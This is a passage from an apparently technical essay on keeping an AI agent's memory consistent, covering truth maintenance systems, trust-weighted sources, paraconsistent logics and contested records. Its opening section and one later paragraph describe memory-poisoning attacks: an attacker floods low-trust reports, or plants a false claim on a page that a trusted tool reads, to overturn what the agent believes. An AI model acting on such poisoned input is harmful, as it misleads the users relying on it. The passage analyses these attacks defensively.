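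The protection held for channels with a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. This follows from the formula, which treats a report with reliability below 0.5 as evidence against its own claim when there are two possible values. In Ana's case, a report of Porto at 0.2 lowers Porto's probability from 0.1 to under 0.03, so more such reports only make the agent more confident in Lisbon. With *n* possible values, the threshold is 1/*n*. For ten possible offices it would be 0.1, and by the same formula about 26 false reports at 0.2 would outweigh four trusted ones at 0.95. Singh's simulation used only one true and one false value, so it did not test this. The calculation also treats repeated reports as independent, which messages from a single attacker are not. A safer design would give an untrusted report no weight in either direction and count each source once.

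The cap lowers accuracy when the untrusted channel is right. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. Part of this loss is probably because the formula counts such corrections as evidence for the opposite.

A false claim can also arrive through a trusted tool that has read an attacker's page. If the claim takes on the tool's trust level, the attack succeeds every time. When Singh gave the claim the trust level of its original source, the success rate returned to 0%. However, Singh did not build the tracking a real agent would need to do this.

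The dependency edges of a truth maintenance system could supply much of that tracking. A conclusion deserves no more trust than the weakest premise in its justification, and if it has several justifications, the strongest one sets the limit. Suppose A came from a stranger with a trust of 0.2, while B came from the office and D from Ana, each with a trust of 0.9. The justification from A and B gives C a trust of 0.2, but the one from D gives it 0.9, so the agent can keep the flight. Without D, C's trust falls to 0.2, and the agent should check with Ana before booking anything.

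## Keeping several possibilities open at once

Until Ana replies, the agent doesn't know whether she works in Lisbon or Porto, and its plans for 13 June may depend on the answer. A JTMS keeps only one current set of beliefs, so the agent would have to pick an office, relabel the store, and relabel it again to examine the other. Johan de Kleer had the same problem with programs that look for faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works. When the measurements contradict this, it has to compare several explanations, each giving up a different assumption.

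*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents the assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS, which can keep several possibilities open at once. The ATMS records every minimal set of assumptions that yields a conclusion, instead of marking the conclusion IN or OUT.

### Environments, labels and nogoods

In Ana's case, the assumptions are A, B, D and P. The rules about closures and leave, and the rule that Ana works at only one office, are premises that always hold. An environment is any set of assumptions, such as {A, B}. A conclusion holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the stored justifications. A nogood is an environment that yields a contradiction, such as {A, P} or any larger set that contains it. The label of a conclusion lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds, so the label of C is {A, B} and {D}.

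Four assumptions form 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, environments. Four of these are inconsistent because they contain both A and P, which leaves 12 consistent ones. C holds in seven of the 12: {A, B} and the six that contain D. The ATMS can list just {A, B} and {D} for C, because C holds in a consistent environment exactly when the environment contains at least one of these sets.

A correct label has four properties. To illustrate them, let G be "The Porto office needs cover for Ana on 13 June", which follows from C and P.

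| Property | Requirement | A label that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The conclusion follows from every environment in the label. | {B}, {D} for C, because the closure alone doesn't show that Ana is off |
| Consistent | No environment in the label contains a nogood. | {A, B, P}, {D, P} for G, because {A, P} is a nogood |
| Complete | Every consistent environment that yields the conclusion contains one from the label. | {A, B} for C, because it leaves out her booked leave |
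| Minimal | No environment in the label contains another. | {A, B}, {D}, {B, D} for C |

### Computing a label

When the problem solver adds a justification, the ATMS updates the label of the conclusion:

1. It takes one environment from the label of each belief that the justification uses and merges them. It does this for every possible combination.
2. It adds the results to the conclusion's existing label and drops any environment that contains another.
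3. It drops any environment that contains a nogood.
4. If the label has changed, it repeats these steps for every justification that uses the conclusion.

If the conclusion is a contradiction, the merged environments become nogoods, and the ATMS removes them and every set that contains one of them from all labels. The table shows the steps of the example.

| New justification | Merged environments | Result |
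|---|---|---|
| C from A and B | {A, B} | C: {A, B} |
| C from D | {D} | C: {A, B}, {D} |
| E from C | {A, B}, {D} | E: {A, B}, {D} |
| Contradiction from A and P | {A, P} | Nogood: {A, P} |
| G from C and P | {A, B, P}, {D, P} | G: {D, P} |
| C from E | {A, B}, {D} | C: no change |

The last row shows the circular case, in which the agent infers from the flight plan that Ana must be off work. Unlike a JTMS, an ATMS needs no special procedure for this, because any environment passed around the loop comes back unchanged or larger, and the second step discards it. The order in which the justifications arrive also doesn't affect the final labels.

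Contradictions are also easier to trace. Suppose we add an assumption, M, to the store from the manager's message that Ana will be at work on 13 June. M contradicts C, so the ATMS merges {M} with each environment in C's label and gets two nogoods, {A, B, M} and {D, M}. A JTMS would need a second trace to find D.

### Switching from Lisbon to Porto

Suppose the agent assumes {A, B, D}. To consider Porto, it looks at {B, D, P} instead and checks each conclusion against its label. C holds in both environments because both contain D. G holds only in the second. If the store had never held D, C would hold in {A, B} but not in {B, P}. The ATMS changes no labels in these cases.

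De Kleer's program stores an environment as a row of bits, one per assumption, so each check takes only a few machine operations. C also never goes OUT temporarily, as it does while a JTMS relabels. One process can ask about Lisbon while another asks about Porto, but the store still needs a lock while the ATMS adds a justification.

### When labels grow too large

Thirty assumptions can form more than a billion environments, but an ATMS stores only the labels and the smallest nogoods, and de Kleer considered it practical with a thousand assumptions. Labels can still grow very large when a conclusion draws on many beliefs that each have several grounds, as many of an agent's summaries do. Suppose a summary of Ana's month rests on ten facts, and two separate messages support each fact. The first step of the update produces 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, environments for the summary, and the second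 step can't drop any of them because none contains another.

A better algorithm is unlikely to solve this completely. Wotawa's lecture slides, *ATMS*, include a proof that deciding whether a given number of assumptions can all hold together is NP-complete. The practical remedies all avoid computing some labels.

*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) describes a program that shortens long labels. When a merge would produce more than about 50 environments, the program can treat a belief involved in it as an assumption. If it did this for all ten facts about Ana's month, the summary's label would shrink from 1,024 environments to one. The program keeps the messages behind each fact in a separate structure. To answer a query, it adds to the environment every fact it treats as an assumption that the environment implies, then checks the label. This makes queries slower but updates much faster. In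 a model of a mechanical linkage, the program handled 810 environments instead of 4,270, and the whole analysis took 244 seconds instead of 480. On a smaller problem, it saved only about three seconds out of 36. This method doesn't help a program that needs to examine every combination.

Focusing, which Forbus and de Kleer proposed in 1988, restricts labels to the environments that currently matter. Wotawa describes two versions. One keeps only environments that are subsets of a chosen set of assumptions, and the other keeps only those on a fixed list. For Ana, a list containing {A, B, D} and {B, D, P} might be enough.

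The agent could also store only the justifications and compute a label when a query needs it. In 1987, Reiter and de Kleer recommended this for programs with many updates and few queries. Agent memory probably fits that description, since an agent stores many records it never needs. The agent can check whether C holds in one given environment without a label, by making a single pass over the justifications. DeCoste and Collins note that the time this takes grows linearly with the total size of the justifications. An agent weighing two or three possibilities could therefore keep the justifications of a JTMS and run this pass once for each possibility. Full labels are worth computing when the agent has to find the conditions under which a conclusion holds.

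### What an agent could do with labels

The agent could state those conditions in its replies. From the label of C, it could tell Ana that she is off on 13 June if her leave still stands, or if she still works in Lisbon and the office is closed that day. The designer can also add an assumption for each source, such as "the office calendar is correct", and make every record from the calendar depend on it. The agent can then use the labels to give answers such as "this holds if the calendar is right".

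Labels can also help the agent decide what to ask. De Kleer describes a circuit program for which the best next measurement is the one that reveals most about the unverified assumptions. If Ana confirms her leave, C holds wherever she works. If she confirms that she works in Lisbon, the agent still has to check that the office is closed. It should therefore ask about her leave first, even though the conflicting records concern her office.

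While it waits, the agent can prepare two rival plans at once. One trip leaves from Lisbon and depends on A and D, and the other leaves from Porto and depends on P and D. A hotel booking that depends only on D belongs to both plans, so the agent works it out only once. The nogood {A, P} prevents the agent from mixing the two plans, for example by booking a taxi in Porto to catch a flight from Lisbon. De Kleer criticised earlier systems for abandoning one side of every contradiction, when a program only needs to avoid conclusions that depend on both sides.

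The same approach lets one store serve users who disagree. If Ana and her manager share an assistant, it can keep both of their statements about 13 June and answer each person from an environment that leaves out the other's statement. An ATMS doesn't record which environment belongs to whom. *The Observer–Situation Lattice* (Alqithami, 2026) adds this by tagging each belief with an observer and a situation. The system ranks observers by how much they know, and those higher up inherit the beliefs of those below. In a small test without any language model, it took 6.9 milliseconds and an ATMS took 11.7, but this difference is tiny compared with the time a model call takes.

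The inheritance rule is a greater concern. A manager ranked above a colleague would also inherit the colleague's mistakes. If an inherited belief conflicts with one of the manager's own, the published procedure deletes the less credible one from the shared store. If that is the colleague's belief, the agent can no longer tell what the colleague thinks. An ATMS can avoid this problem by using separate assumptions, such as "Ana's statements are right" and "the manager's statements are right".

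### Sets of evidence in AutoResearch

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already stores something close to ATMS labels. In it, a group of agents searches the literature, runs experiments and drafts scientific papers. A ledger records the evidence for each claim, so that when someone corrects an experiment, the system can find the claims and sentences that relied on it. Each claim has one or more sufficient sets of evidence, and it stands as long as every item in at least one set still stands. If C were a claim in the ledger, its sufficient sets would be {A, B} and {D}.

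Kumar and colleagues map the ledger onto both kinds of truth maintenance system:

| Ledger | JTMS | ATMS |
|---|---|---|
| Item of evidence | Assumption that is switched on | Assumption |
| Sufficient set | In-list of one justification | One environment |
| All sufficient sets of a claim | All its justifications | Its label |
| Rejecting evidence | Retracting the assumption and relabelling | Looking at an environment without it |
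| Claim stands | Node is IN | Current environment contains one from the label |
| Contradicting evidence, which only marks the claim as contested | Contradiction node | Nogood |

They checked this mapping on 300 computer-generated research histories, from which they rejected 900 items of evidence. They ran the test on four versions of the dependency graph: one that was correct, one that lacked 20% of its links, one that listed joint evidence as separate reasons, and one that contained false links. A JTMS and an ATMS both agreed with an independent reference program in all 3,600 cases. The ledger agreed in 3,551, and the 49 disagreements came from details of its bookkeeping, such as two links between the same pair of records.

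For ordinary withdrawals from a single set of beliefs, then, an ATMS has no advantage over a JTMS. All the programs, including the reference, worked from the same damaged graphs, so their agreement doesn't mean the answers were right.

In another test, Kumar and colleagues damaged the graph and measured what share of the sentences that had lost their support stayed in a paper. None stayed when the graph was correct, but 17.2% did when 5% of the links were missing. Adding 10% false links raised the share to 23.4%, because a false link can look like an alternative support. When joint evidence was listed as separate reasons, 57.1% stayed, although each piece of evidence was still linked to its claim. The same mistake in Ana's case would give C the label {A}, {B}, {D}. C would then remain after the loss of both A and D, because B, the closure of an office where Ana no longer works, would still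 count as enough support.

These percentages depend on how Kumar and colleagues generated the graphs, so they don't predict error rates for real agents. The ledger also relies on agents or people to declare which evidence is sufficient for each claim.

### Rival conclusions with scores

An ATMS records what follows from each possibility, but not how likely each one is. The memory system BeliefMem does almost the opposite. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service, gets no reply several times, and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary. BeliefMem would also store the possibility of a temporary fault, give each conclusion a score, and show the model both when retrieving the record. It shows at most four rival conclusions about any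 one attribute.

When a new message supports a stored conclusion, the score *p* rises to

min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), 0.99),

where *s* is the strength that a language model assigns to the new evidence. If Lisbon has a score of 0.8 as Ana's office and a further message supports it with strength 0.7, the score becomes 0.94. When a message supports a rival instead, the score drops to 0.25. After P arrives, Lisbon would therefore have 0.25, and Porto would enter with a score between 0.7 and 0.9.

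Under these rules, Lisbon falls to 0.25 whether one message or fifty had supported it, and even if a stranger sent the message about Porto. The newest statement always ranks first, as under a simple latest-value rule, but the older conclusion stays in the model's input, so the model can reassess the ranking.

On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem scored 42.4 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. Mem0 scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, but its developers had reported 41.0. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the tasks using half of the available training records and 58.7% using all of them. The best competitor completed 54.0%.

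It isn't clear how much of this comes from keeping rival conclusions. Without them, BeliefMem's LoCoMo score fell to 22.6, far below that of Mem0, which also stores single conclusions. The reduced version was therefore probably a poor example of a single-conclusion memory. In a more relevant test on ALFWorld, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many false conclusions planted in its memory as a system that kept one conclusion at a time.

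BeliefMem has no links from one attribute to another. Whether Ana is off work on 13 June would be an attribute of its own, and its score would stay the same when Lisbon fell to 0.25. Combining the scores with ATMS labels would solve this. Suppose B and D each have a score of 0.9. If the scores were independent probabilities, the environment {A, B} would have a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and C would have

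1 − (1 − 0.225)(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.92.

Without D, C's value would be only 0.225, and the agent should not book the flight. The calculation would need adjusting if two environments shared an assumption. The result would also be only a rough guide, because the scores are "not calibrated probabilities", as Liao and colleagues state.

### Judgements that may be wrong

In an agent, a language model supplies many of the justifications and nogoods, and some will be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly records {B, D} as a nogood, on the grounds that nobody would book leave for a day when their office is closed. Nine environments would then count as consistent instead of 12, and C would hold in four of them instead of seven. The nogood would also rule out {A, B, D}, which is everything the agent believed before P arrived.

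A false justification can do similar damage. If the model records that A alone yields C, {A} enters the label of C, and the update drops the correct environment {A, B} because it is a superset of {A}.

Such errors are hard to undo. De Kleer advises against removing a justification directly, because some nogoods may have depended on it and almost any label might then need recomputing. A better approach is to attach an extra assumption to each doubtful judgement from the start. If J is "the model was right that B and D conflict", the nogood becomes {B, D, J}, and the agent can cancel it by no longer assuming J. But each extra assumption doubles the number of possible environments, and an agent that distrusted all its inferences would need an extra assumption for each one.

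Wotawa describes an alternative, a possibilistic ATMS, in which each justification and nogood has a weight between 0 and 1. As with trust in sources, a conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest step in its support. It can still hold in a contradictory environment if its support is stronger than the contradiction. If the false nogood {B, D} had a weight of 0.4 and D supported C with 0.9, the agent could believe B and D together and still conclude C. The method only compares weights, so they need to be in the right order but don't need to be accurate probabilities. A language model can probably get the order right more often than the probabilities.

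Different wordings of the same conclusion cause trouble here, as they do in Kumiho. De Kleer warns that an ATMS loses many of its advantages if those wordings don't share a node. Suppose the agent stores "Ana is off on 13 June" with the label {A, B}, and later stores "Ana isn't working on 13 June" with the label {D}. After Ana's move, the agent would withdraw one record and keep the other.

### The price of each possibility

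In a symbolic program, a conclusion reached while exploring one possibility also holds in any other that includes the beliefs it was derived from, because the rule that produced it used only those beliefs. A language model's conclusion may depend on anything in its context window. If the model planned the Lisbon trip with Ana's old emails and home address in its context window, the agent can't be sure which parts of the plan would also suit Porto, unless the model cited everything it used.

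The safest approach is to run the model again with only the records that hold in {B, D, P}. Labels work well for selecting these records. Leaving out the records about Lisbon should also help the model, since Yadav found that a small model answered less accurately when an outdated value stayed in its context.

But every run takes time and money. Three open yes-or-no questions produce up to eight combinations, and ten produce up to 1,024. An agent can realistically explore only the few that would change what it does next, and it can often avoid even those by asking. If Ana confirms that her leave still stands, the agent doesn't need separate runs for Lisbon and Porto to work out whether she is free to fly on 13 June.

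## Storing contradictions without drawing false conclusions from them

An ATMS can hold both A and P because it never reasons from the two together. Most memory stores don't have environments, so the reader may receive both records at once, along with the rule that Ana has only one office. In classical logic, the two records and the rule together entail every sentence. Logicians call this explosion, and they have found several ways to prevent it.

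### Explosion in four lines

P and the one-office rule together imply that Ana does not work at the Lisbon office ("not A"). Let X be an unrelated sentence, such as "Ana has cancelled her leave".

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | It is in the store. |
| 2 | Not A | It follows from P and the one-office rule. |
| 3 | A or X | If A is true, "A or X" is true whatever X is. |
| 4 | X | By line 3, at least one of A and X is true, and line 2 rules out A. |

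Line 3 follows by addition, and line 4 follows by disjunctive syllogism. People use both without trouble when their premises are consistent. Here the same four lines would also prove that Ana has not cancelled her leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century.

A logic is paraconsistent if contradictions don't explode in it. That leaves open which step to block, and the main approaches differ.

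| Approach | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Belnap and Dunn's four-valued logic, Priest's LP | Line 4 |
| Relevance logic | Line 4 |
| Logics of formal inconsistency | Line 4, unless the store marks A as consistent |
| Adaptive logic | Line 4, once a contradiction about A has come to light |
| Maximal consistent subsets | Using line 2 together with line 3, which rests on A |
| Analytic containment | Line 3 as well as line 4, because A contains nothing about X |

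### Told true and told false

Belnap's four values, for which J. Michael Dunn supplied much of the logic, record whether any source has affirmed a sentence and whether any source has denied it. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, stress that the two answers are independent. One source may deny what another has affirmed, and a sentence that no source has affirmed has not necessarily been denied.

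| Value | Told true | Told false | Value of the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | False |
| False | no | yes | True |
| Both | yes | yes | Both |
| Neither | no | no | Neither |

Negation swaps the two answers. A conjunction counts as told true if both parts do, and as told false if at least one part does. This gives the following table.

| and | True | Both | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
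| **True** | True | Both | Neither | False |
| **Both** | Both | Both | False | False |
| **Neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| **False** | False | False | False | False |

Surprisingly, joining a "both" statement and a "neither" statement with "and" gives "false". Suppose the store has conflicting reports about whether Ana works in Lisbon and none about whether the office is closed. "Ana works in Lisbon and the office is closed" is then "false", because a source has denied the first part and no source has affirmed the second. An agent that showed the user only this result would hide the conflict about where Ana works.

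A disjunction, by contrast, is told true if either part is. An inference is valid if the conclusion is told true whenever all the premises are. Let A have the value "both" and X the value "neither". Then "A or X" is told true because A is, and "not A" is told true because A is also told false. But X is not told true, so disjunctive syllogism is invalid and the argument for explosion stops at line 4.

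This protection also blocks useful inferences. Suppose Ana has a seat on the morning or the evening flight, and the airline says she has no seat on the morning flight. The agent should conclude that she is on the evening flight, but the four-valued logic does not allow this even when the records are consistent. Antunes and Rodrigues point out that the logic also lacks a conditional that supports modus ponens, the step from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to "ψ". The agent therefore couldn't use the rule about office closures if that rule were a sentence in the logic. They remedy this by moving to David Nelson's N4, a related logic with a suitable conditional. A simpler option for a memory store is to keep rules out of the logic and record each use of a rule as a justification.

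Graham Priest's LP, the "logic of paradox", drops the value "neither", so every sentence is true, false or both. Priest wanted a logic for the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". LP is less suitable for an agent's memory, which has no information on most questions and so needs the value "neither".

### Marking which beliefs are settled

Logics of formal inconsistency, which grew out of Newton da Costa's work in Brazil, restore the lost inferences selectively. They add an operator, written ∘, where ∘A means that A is consistent. A and "not A" alone do not entail everything, but

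∘A, A, ¬A ⊢ X

holds for every X. If the agent marks the claim about the morning seat as consistent, disjunctive syllogism works again for that claim, and Ana is on the evening flight. The mark is a commitment, because a later contradiction about the morning seat would explode.

Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, read ∘ as reliability, meaning that the agent is unwilling to change its mind. They also describe a version of AGM belief change that Testa and others built on this idea. In this version, an agent can add "not A" to a belief set that contains A without losing everything else, which ordinary AGM does not allow for logically closed sets. It can later give up either one. But if the set contains ∘A, the agent may not give up A, and adding "not A" makes the set trivial, so that it entails everything. Screened revision,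 which also protects a core of beliefs, would reject "not A" instead. For software, rejecting the new belief and raising an alarm is clearly better than letting the store become trivial.

Adaptive logic, which Diderik Batens pioneered, treats every sentence as consistent until a contradiction turns up, and then withdraws the conclusions that relied on that assumption, so it needs no marks. The agent would conclude that Ana is on the evening flight, and withdraw this if another message placed her on the morning one. A JTMS can imitate this by putting "the records about the morning seat conflict with each other" in the out-list of the conclusion's justification.

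### Reasoning from the consistent parts

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 to leave classical logic unchanged but apply it only to maximal consistent subsets of the premises. In a memory store, such a subset is a consistent set of records that would become contradictory if any other record from the store were added. Suppose the store holds A, B, D and P, the rules are beyond dispute, and the maximal consistent subsets are {A, B, D} and {B, D, P}. In an ATMS, these are the largest consistent environments. Neither contains both A and P, so the proof of explosion can't start.

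In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, the agent accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. It would accept "Ana works in Lisbon" and "Ana works in Porto" separately, but not their conjunction. In a stricter version, the agent accepts only what follows from every subset. It would then believe B, C, D and "Ana works in Lisbon or in Porto". It would believe C because D supports it in both subsets. Without D, C would follow only from A and B, and the agent would not accept it.

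In *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024), a reworded edition of a 1992 paper, Roos ranks the records by reliability. Much like Nebel's procedure, the program then works down the list and keeps each record that is consistent with those already kept. If records tie, it tries every way of ordering them and accepts only the conclusions that follow under every ordering.

One of Roos's examples shows why the agent should keep rejected records. Suppose an email states that Ana does not work in Lisbon and has no leave on 13 June. The agent ranks D above the email and the email above A. The email contradicts A, so the agent rejects A. But the email also contradicts D, so the agent rejects the email too and no longer has a reason to reject A. For each rejected premise, Roos's program stores the other premises that led to its rejection, and it restores the premise when one of those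 is itself rejected. An agent that had deleted A on reading the email would have lost it needlessly.

An agent can also keep conflicting records apart by sorting them by speaker. Stanisław Jaśkowski's discussive logic of 1948 treats each participant's statements as self-consistent and never combines them with another participant's. This is too strict for an agent. If Ana says that she works in Lisbon and the office calendar shows the closure, the agent must combine the two to reach C. Brown and Priest's 2004 method, "chunk and permeate", keeps information in separate chunks but lets some of it pass between them, and the designer has to decide what may pass.

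The number of maximal consistent subsets doubles with each unrelated pair of conflicting records. But a question about Ana's office depends on only one of those pairs, so an agent that can trace which records bear on a question needs to compare only two cases.

### What SNeBR combined

Martins and Shapiro's SNeBR did this tracing inside a paraconsistent logic. As Shapiro explains, each of its rules of inference includes a calculation of the conclusion's assumptions, whereas de Kleer's ATMS relies on a separate problem solver to report each justification. If SNeBR splits "φ and ψ" into its parts, each part keeps the assumptions of the original statement. If it applies modus ponens, the conclusion gets the assumptions of both premises. SNeBR would automatically record A, B and the rule about closures as assumptions of C, so none could be left out by mistake.

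Its relevance logic prevents explosion by requiring a connection between premises and conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "if φ then ψ" can be a logical truth in such logics only if φ and ψ share at least one basic sentence. "A and not A" shares none with "Ana has cancelled her leave", so the first does not entail the second.

SNeBR may not have needed both protections. Suppose a program uses classical logic and derives X from A and P. If it also tracks assumptions, it records the set {A, P} with X. This set is a nogood, so an ATMS would remove it from X's label, and X would not hold in any context. SNeBR's successor, SNePSwD, went back to classical logic. A designer who records dependencies can therefore get much of the benefit of a paraconsistent logic without adopting one.

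### What a language model does with a contradiction

A language model does not work out everything that follows from its input. Given A and P, it is very unlikely to conclude that Ana has cancelled her leave, so explosion is not the main danger.

The danger returns if the agent passes its records to a logic solver. In some systems, a model translates text into formulas and a solver does the deduction. Many solvers prove a statement by adding its negation to the premises and looking for a contradiction. If the premises already contradict each other, this method "proves" any statement, including both that Ana is free on 13 June and that she isn't. The agent should check that the premises are consistent before it relies on such a proof.

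When the model answers directly, it can make two other mistakes. It may use one record without mentioning the other, and tell Ana that her office is closed on 13 June. Or it may blend the two and write that she divides her time between Lisbon and Porto, which is not in any source. Blending is worse for a memory store because the writer may save the invented sentence as a new record. That sentence conflicts with the one-office rule, but it reads like a sensible reconciliation, and a later reader would have no reason to doubt it.

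Part of the problem is that many memory systems treat all retrieved items as equally reliable, as *MMA* (2026) observes. In its case study, the memory system MIRIX retrieves an irrelevant record that closely resembles the question, while a system with reliability signals finds the credible record. Without such signals, the model has to judge by content and wording. In Singh's tests, this usually misled the model when the false statements sounded confident. But those tests asked for a single value, so they couldn't give credit for the answer "the records disagree", which an agent should give to many questions.

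### Asking a model for both sides

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) puts Belnap's two questions directly to a language model. One prompt asks whether the model can verify a claim, and another asks whether it can refute it. The program repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer. The claim counts as true if the model can verify it but not refute it, and as false if the model can refute it but not verify it. If the model does both, the result is a "glut", and if it does neither, a "gap".

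They tested this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the answers were right. They used six models, the larger of which were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For comparison, they also asked the same models a single true-or-false question about each pair. Scores are macro F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, out of 100.

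| Benchmark and models | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Share decided, two questions | Gluts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger | 63.3 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| GPQA, smaller | 55.9 | 60.8 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 19.7 |
| SimpleQA, larger | 65.7 | 73.6 | 58.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| SimpleQA, smaller | 57.0 | 62.4 | 49.9 | 30.1 | 20.0 |

The two-question score is about six points higher, but it leaves out every glut and gap, which make up over 40% of the pairs, while the single-question score covers every pair. Any method should score better when it skips its harder cases. A fairer comparison would add a confidence rating to the single question and leave out the same share of pairs, starting with the least confident answers. The two questions also used about twice as many tokens.

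The gluts are more interesting for a memory store. Allen and colleagues interpret them as real inconsistency in the model's knowledge. However, the rates differ between model families on the same questions. In one set of SimpleQA runs, the GPT models produced 59.0% gluts and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced 19.6% gluts and 30.4% gaps. Some models may simply be more likely to follow the prompt's instruction, whether that is to verify or to refute. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but a designer should expect the number of contested records to change when the model changes.

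They then built a full Belnap computer, a reasoning program that consults a model about each basic claim. It received 228 statements about medicines, including deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". It inferred 712 more, each of which GPT-4o evaluated. The program found 92 gluts, or claims marked both true and false, including those about all 25 opioids that a rule had made non-addictive. These contradictions did not make every other claim follow, and correct conclusions, such as that ibuprofen relieves pain, remained usable. Drawing the inferences took under ten milliseconds, but the whole run took nearly 13 minutes because of the model calls.

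Allen and colleagues prove that their logic stays sound and complete when a language model supplies the basic facts. The proof assumes that the wording of each claim faithfully expresses its formula, and that the program saves the model's first verdict on each claim and reuses it. The verdicts don't have to be correct, so the theorem would hold even if the program chose each one at random and saved it.

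The saved verdicts can also go out of date when the memory changes, as the verdict on A does after Ana's move. The program can clear such an entry and ask again, but Allen and colleagues leave the wider question of revision open and mention truth maintenance as one possibility.

A model also doesn't know where Ana works, so both prompts would produce a gap unless the agent supplied the records. Allen and colleagues suggest adding retrieved documents to the prompts, with separate searches for verification and refutation. Separating the searches could matter a good deal, because a search for text resembling "Ana works at the Lisbon office" will mostly find support for it, while a search for signs that she has left is more likely to find P.

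### A contested state for records

A designer can use the two questions in an agent's memory without adopting the rest of the logic. Each important record would have one field that lists the evidence for it and another that lists the evidence against it. These fields determine the record's state, and the designer can set a rule for how the agent should act in each state.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | State | What the agent may do |
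|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Supported | Act on it |
| no | yes | Opposed | Treat it as false |
| yes | yes | Contested | Report both sides, and take only steps that are right either way or easy to undo |
| no | no | Unknown | Look it up or ask |

A JTMS can already store a contradiction, since a claim and its negation have separate nodes. When both nodes are IN, the agent can leave the claim contested just by postponing the search for an assumption to drop.

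The two fields are not enough for inferred records. Suppose A is contested, B is not, and the store lacks D. The agent infers C from A and B. Nobody has denied C, so its fields show support and no opposition, like those of an undisputed fact. They do not show the dispute about A, and the agent books the flight. Belnap's values alone do not prevent this. The store must also pass the warning along the dependency edges, as it does with limits on trust, and treat C as doubtful unless C has a justification that does not depend on contested records, which it has when D is in the store.

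The strict and lenient versions of Rescher and Manor's method suggest a rule for actions. The agent should take an action it can't undo only if the beliefs behind it follow from every maximal consistent subset. For a reversible action, such as placing a free hold on a seat, one subset is enough, provided the agent mentions the condition. With D in the store, the agent can book the flight before the question of Ana's office is settled, but without D it should hold a seat and ask her.

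If any denial could make A contested, an attacker could stop the agent from acting on A just by sending an email. The agent should therefore require a minimum level of trust before adding a message to the field for opposing evidence, and it can set a higher minimum for facts that Ana has confirmed. The higher minimum would mark those facts as reliable, as ∘ does, but contradicting one of them would not make every statement derivable.

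Four values may not be enough when several agents share a memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* makes this point about a server that collects reports from other computers. One computer may report that a sentence is only true, while another reports that it is both true and false. The server then has conflicting information about whether there is a conflict. Agents can avoid this by passing on the original messages instead of the states they computed from them, so that the server fills in the two fields itself.

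*Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* describes a system that keeps contested content in a "Flagged Bin", separate from its three other memory tiers, which are working memory, summaries and an archive. The system screens text before storing it, partly by checking whether it is true. The paper reports fewer false memories and better answers on existing benchmarks.

A separate bin keeps doubtful material out of the reader's ordinary context, but if P went into the bin because it contradicted A, A would stay in working memory with no sign of the conflict. Moving both records would leave the agent with no record of Ana's office in working memory. A link from A to the contents of the bin would avoid both problems, as long as the search always followed it.

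### When to keep a contradiction and when to resolve it

*Learning to Remember* (2026) argues that systems which leave contradictions unresolved until someone asks a question become brittle when a long stream of text brings frequent updates. Its agent instead learns by trial and reward to update and delete entries as the text arrives. Late resolution also repeats the work for every question, and separate calls may reach different answers, so an agent could plan Monday's task around Lisbon and Tuesday's around Porto.

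The reason to wait before resolving a contradiction is that the agent will usually have more information later. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) argue in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* that most contradictions are provisional. They come from mistakes, faulty instruments or unfinished theories, and later information can settle them. A database can also become contradictory when its rules change. If Ana's company stops letting people belong to two offices, A and P begin to conflict although neither record has changed. If the agent deleted one immediately, it would be guessing which one to delete.

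Some contradictions can't be resolved. An agent with 10,000 records, each 99.9% likely to be true and independent of the others, has about a 1 in 22,000 chance that all of them are true. It should believe each record, and also believe that at least one is false. These beliefs contradict each other, and more evidence about any one record won't change that. Philosophers call this the paradox of the preface, after an author who stands by every sentence of a book but admits in the preface that it must contain errors. A designer also can't count on finding every conflict, because no general procedure detects all contradictions in a store of logical sentences. Even an agent that resolves the conflicts it finds needs to behave sensibly when others remain.

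An agent doesn't have to resolve a conflict as soon as it detects one. The writer can link A and P when P arrives, while the message and its source are still in its context window, and the decision can wait until something depends on it. If Ana has plainly said that she has moved, the agent should give A's period an end date immediately. If she and her manager disagree about 13 June, the agent should keep both statements and not choose between them.

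Waiting should have a limit, though, because a store full of open questions would make every answer longer and more hesitant. Each contested record could therefore include a question whose answer would settle it and the date by which the agent needs that answer. For Ana's office, the question is where she will be working on 13 June, and the date is the last day the airline will hold her seat.

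## Beliefs the memory store does not control

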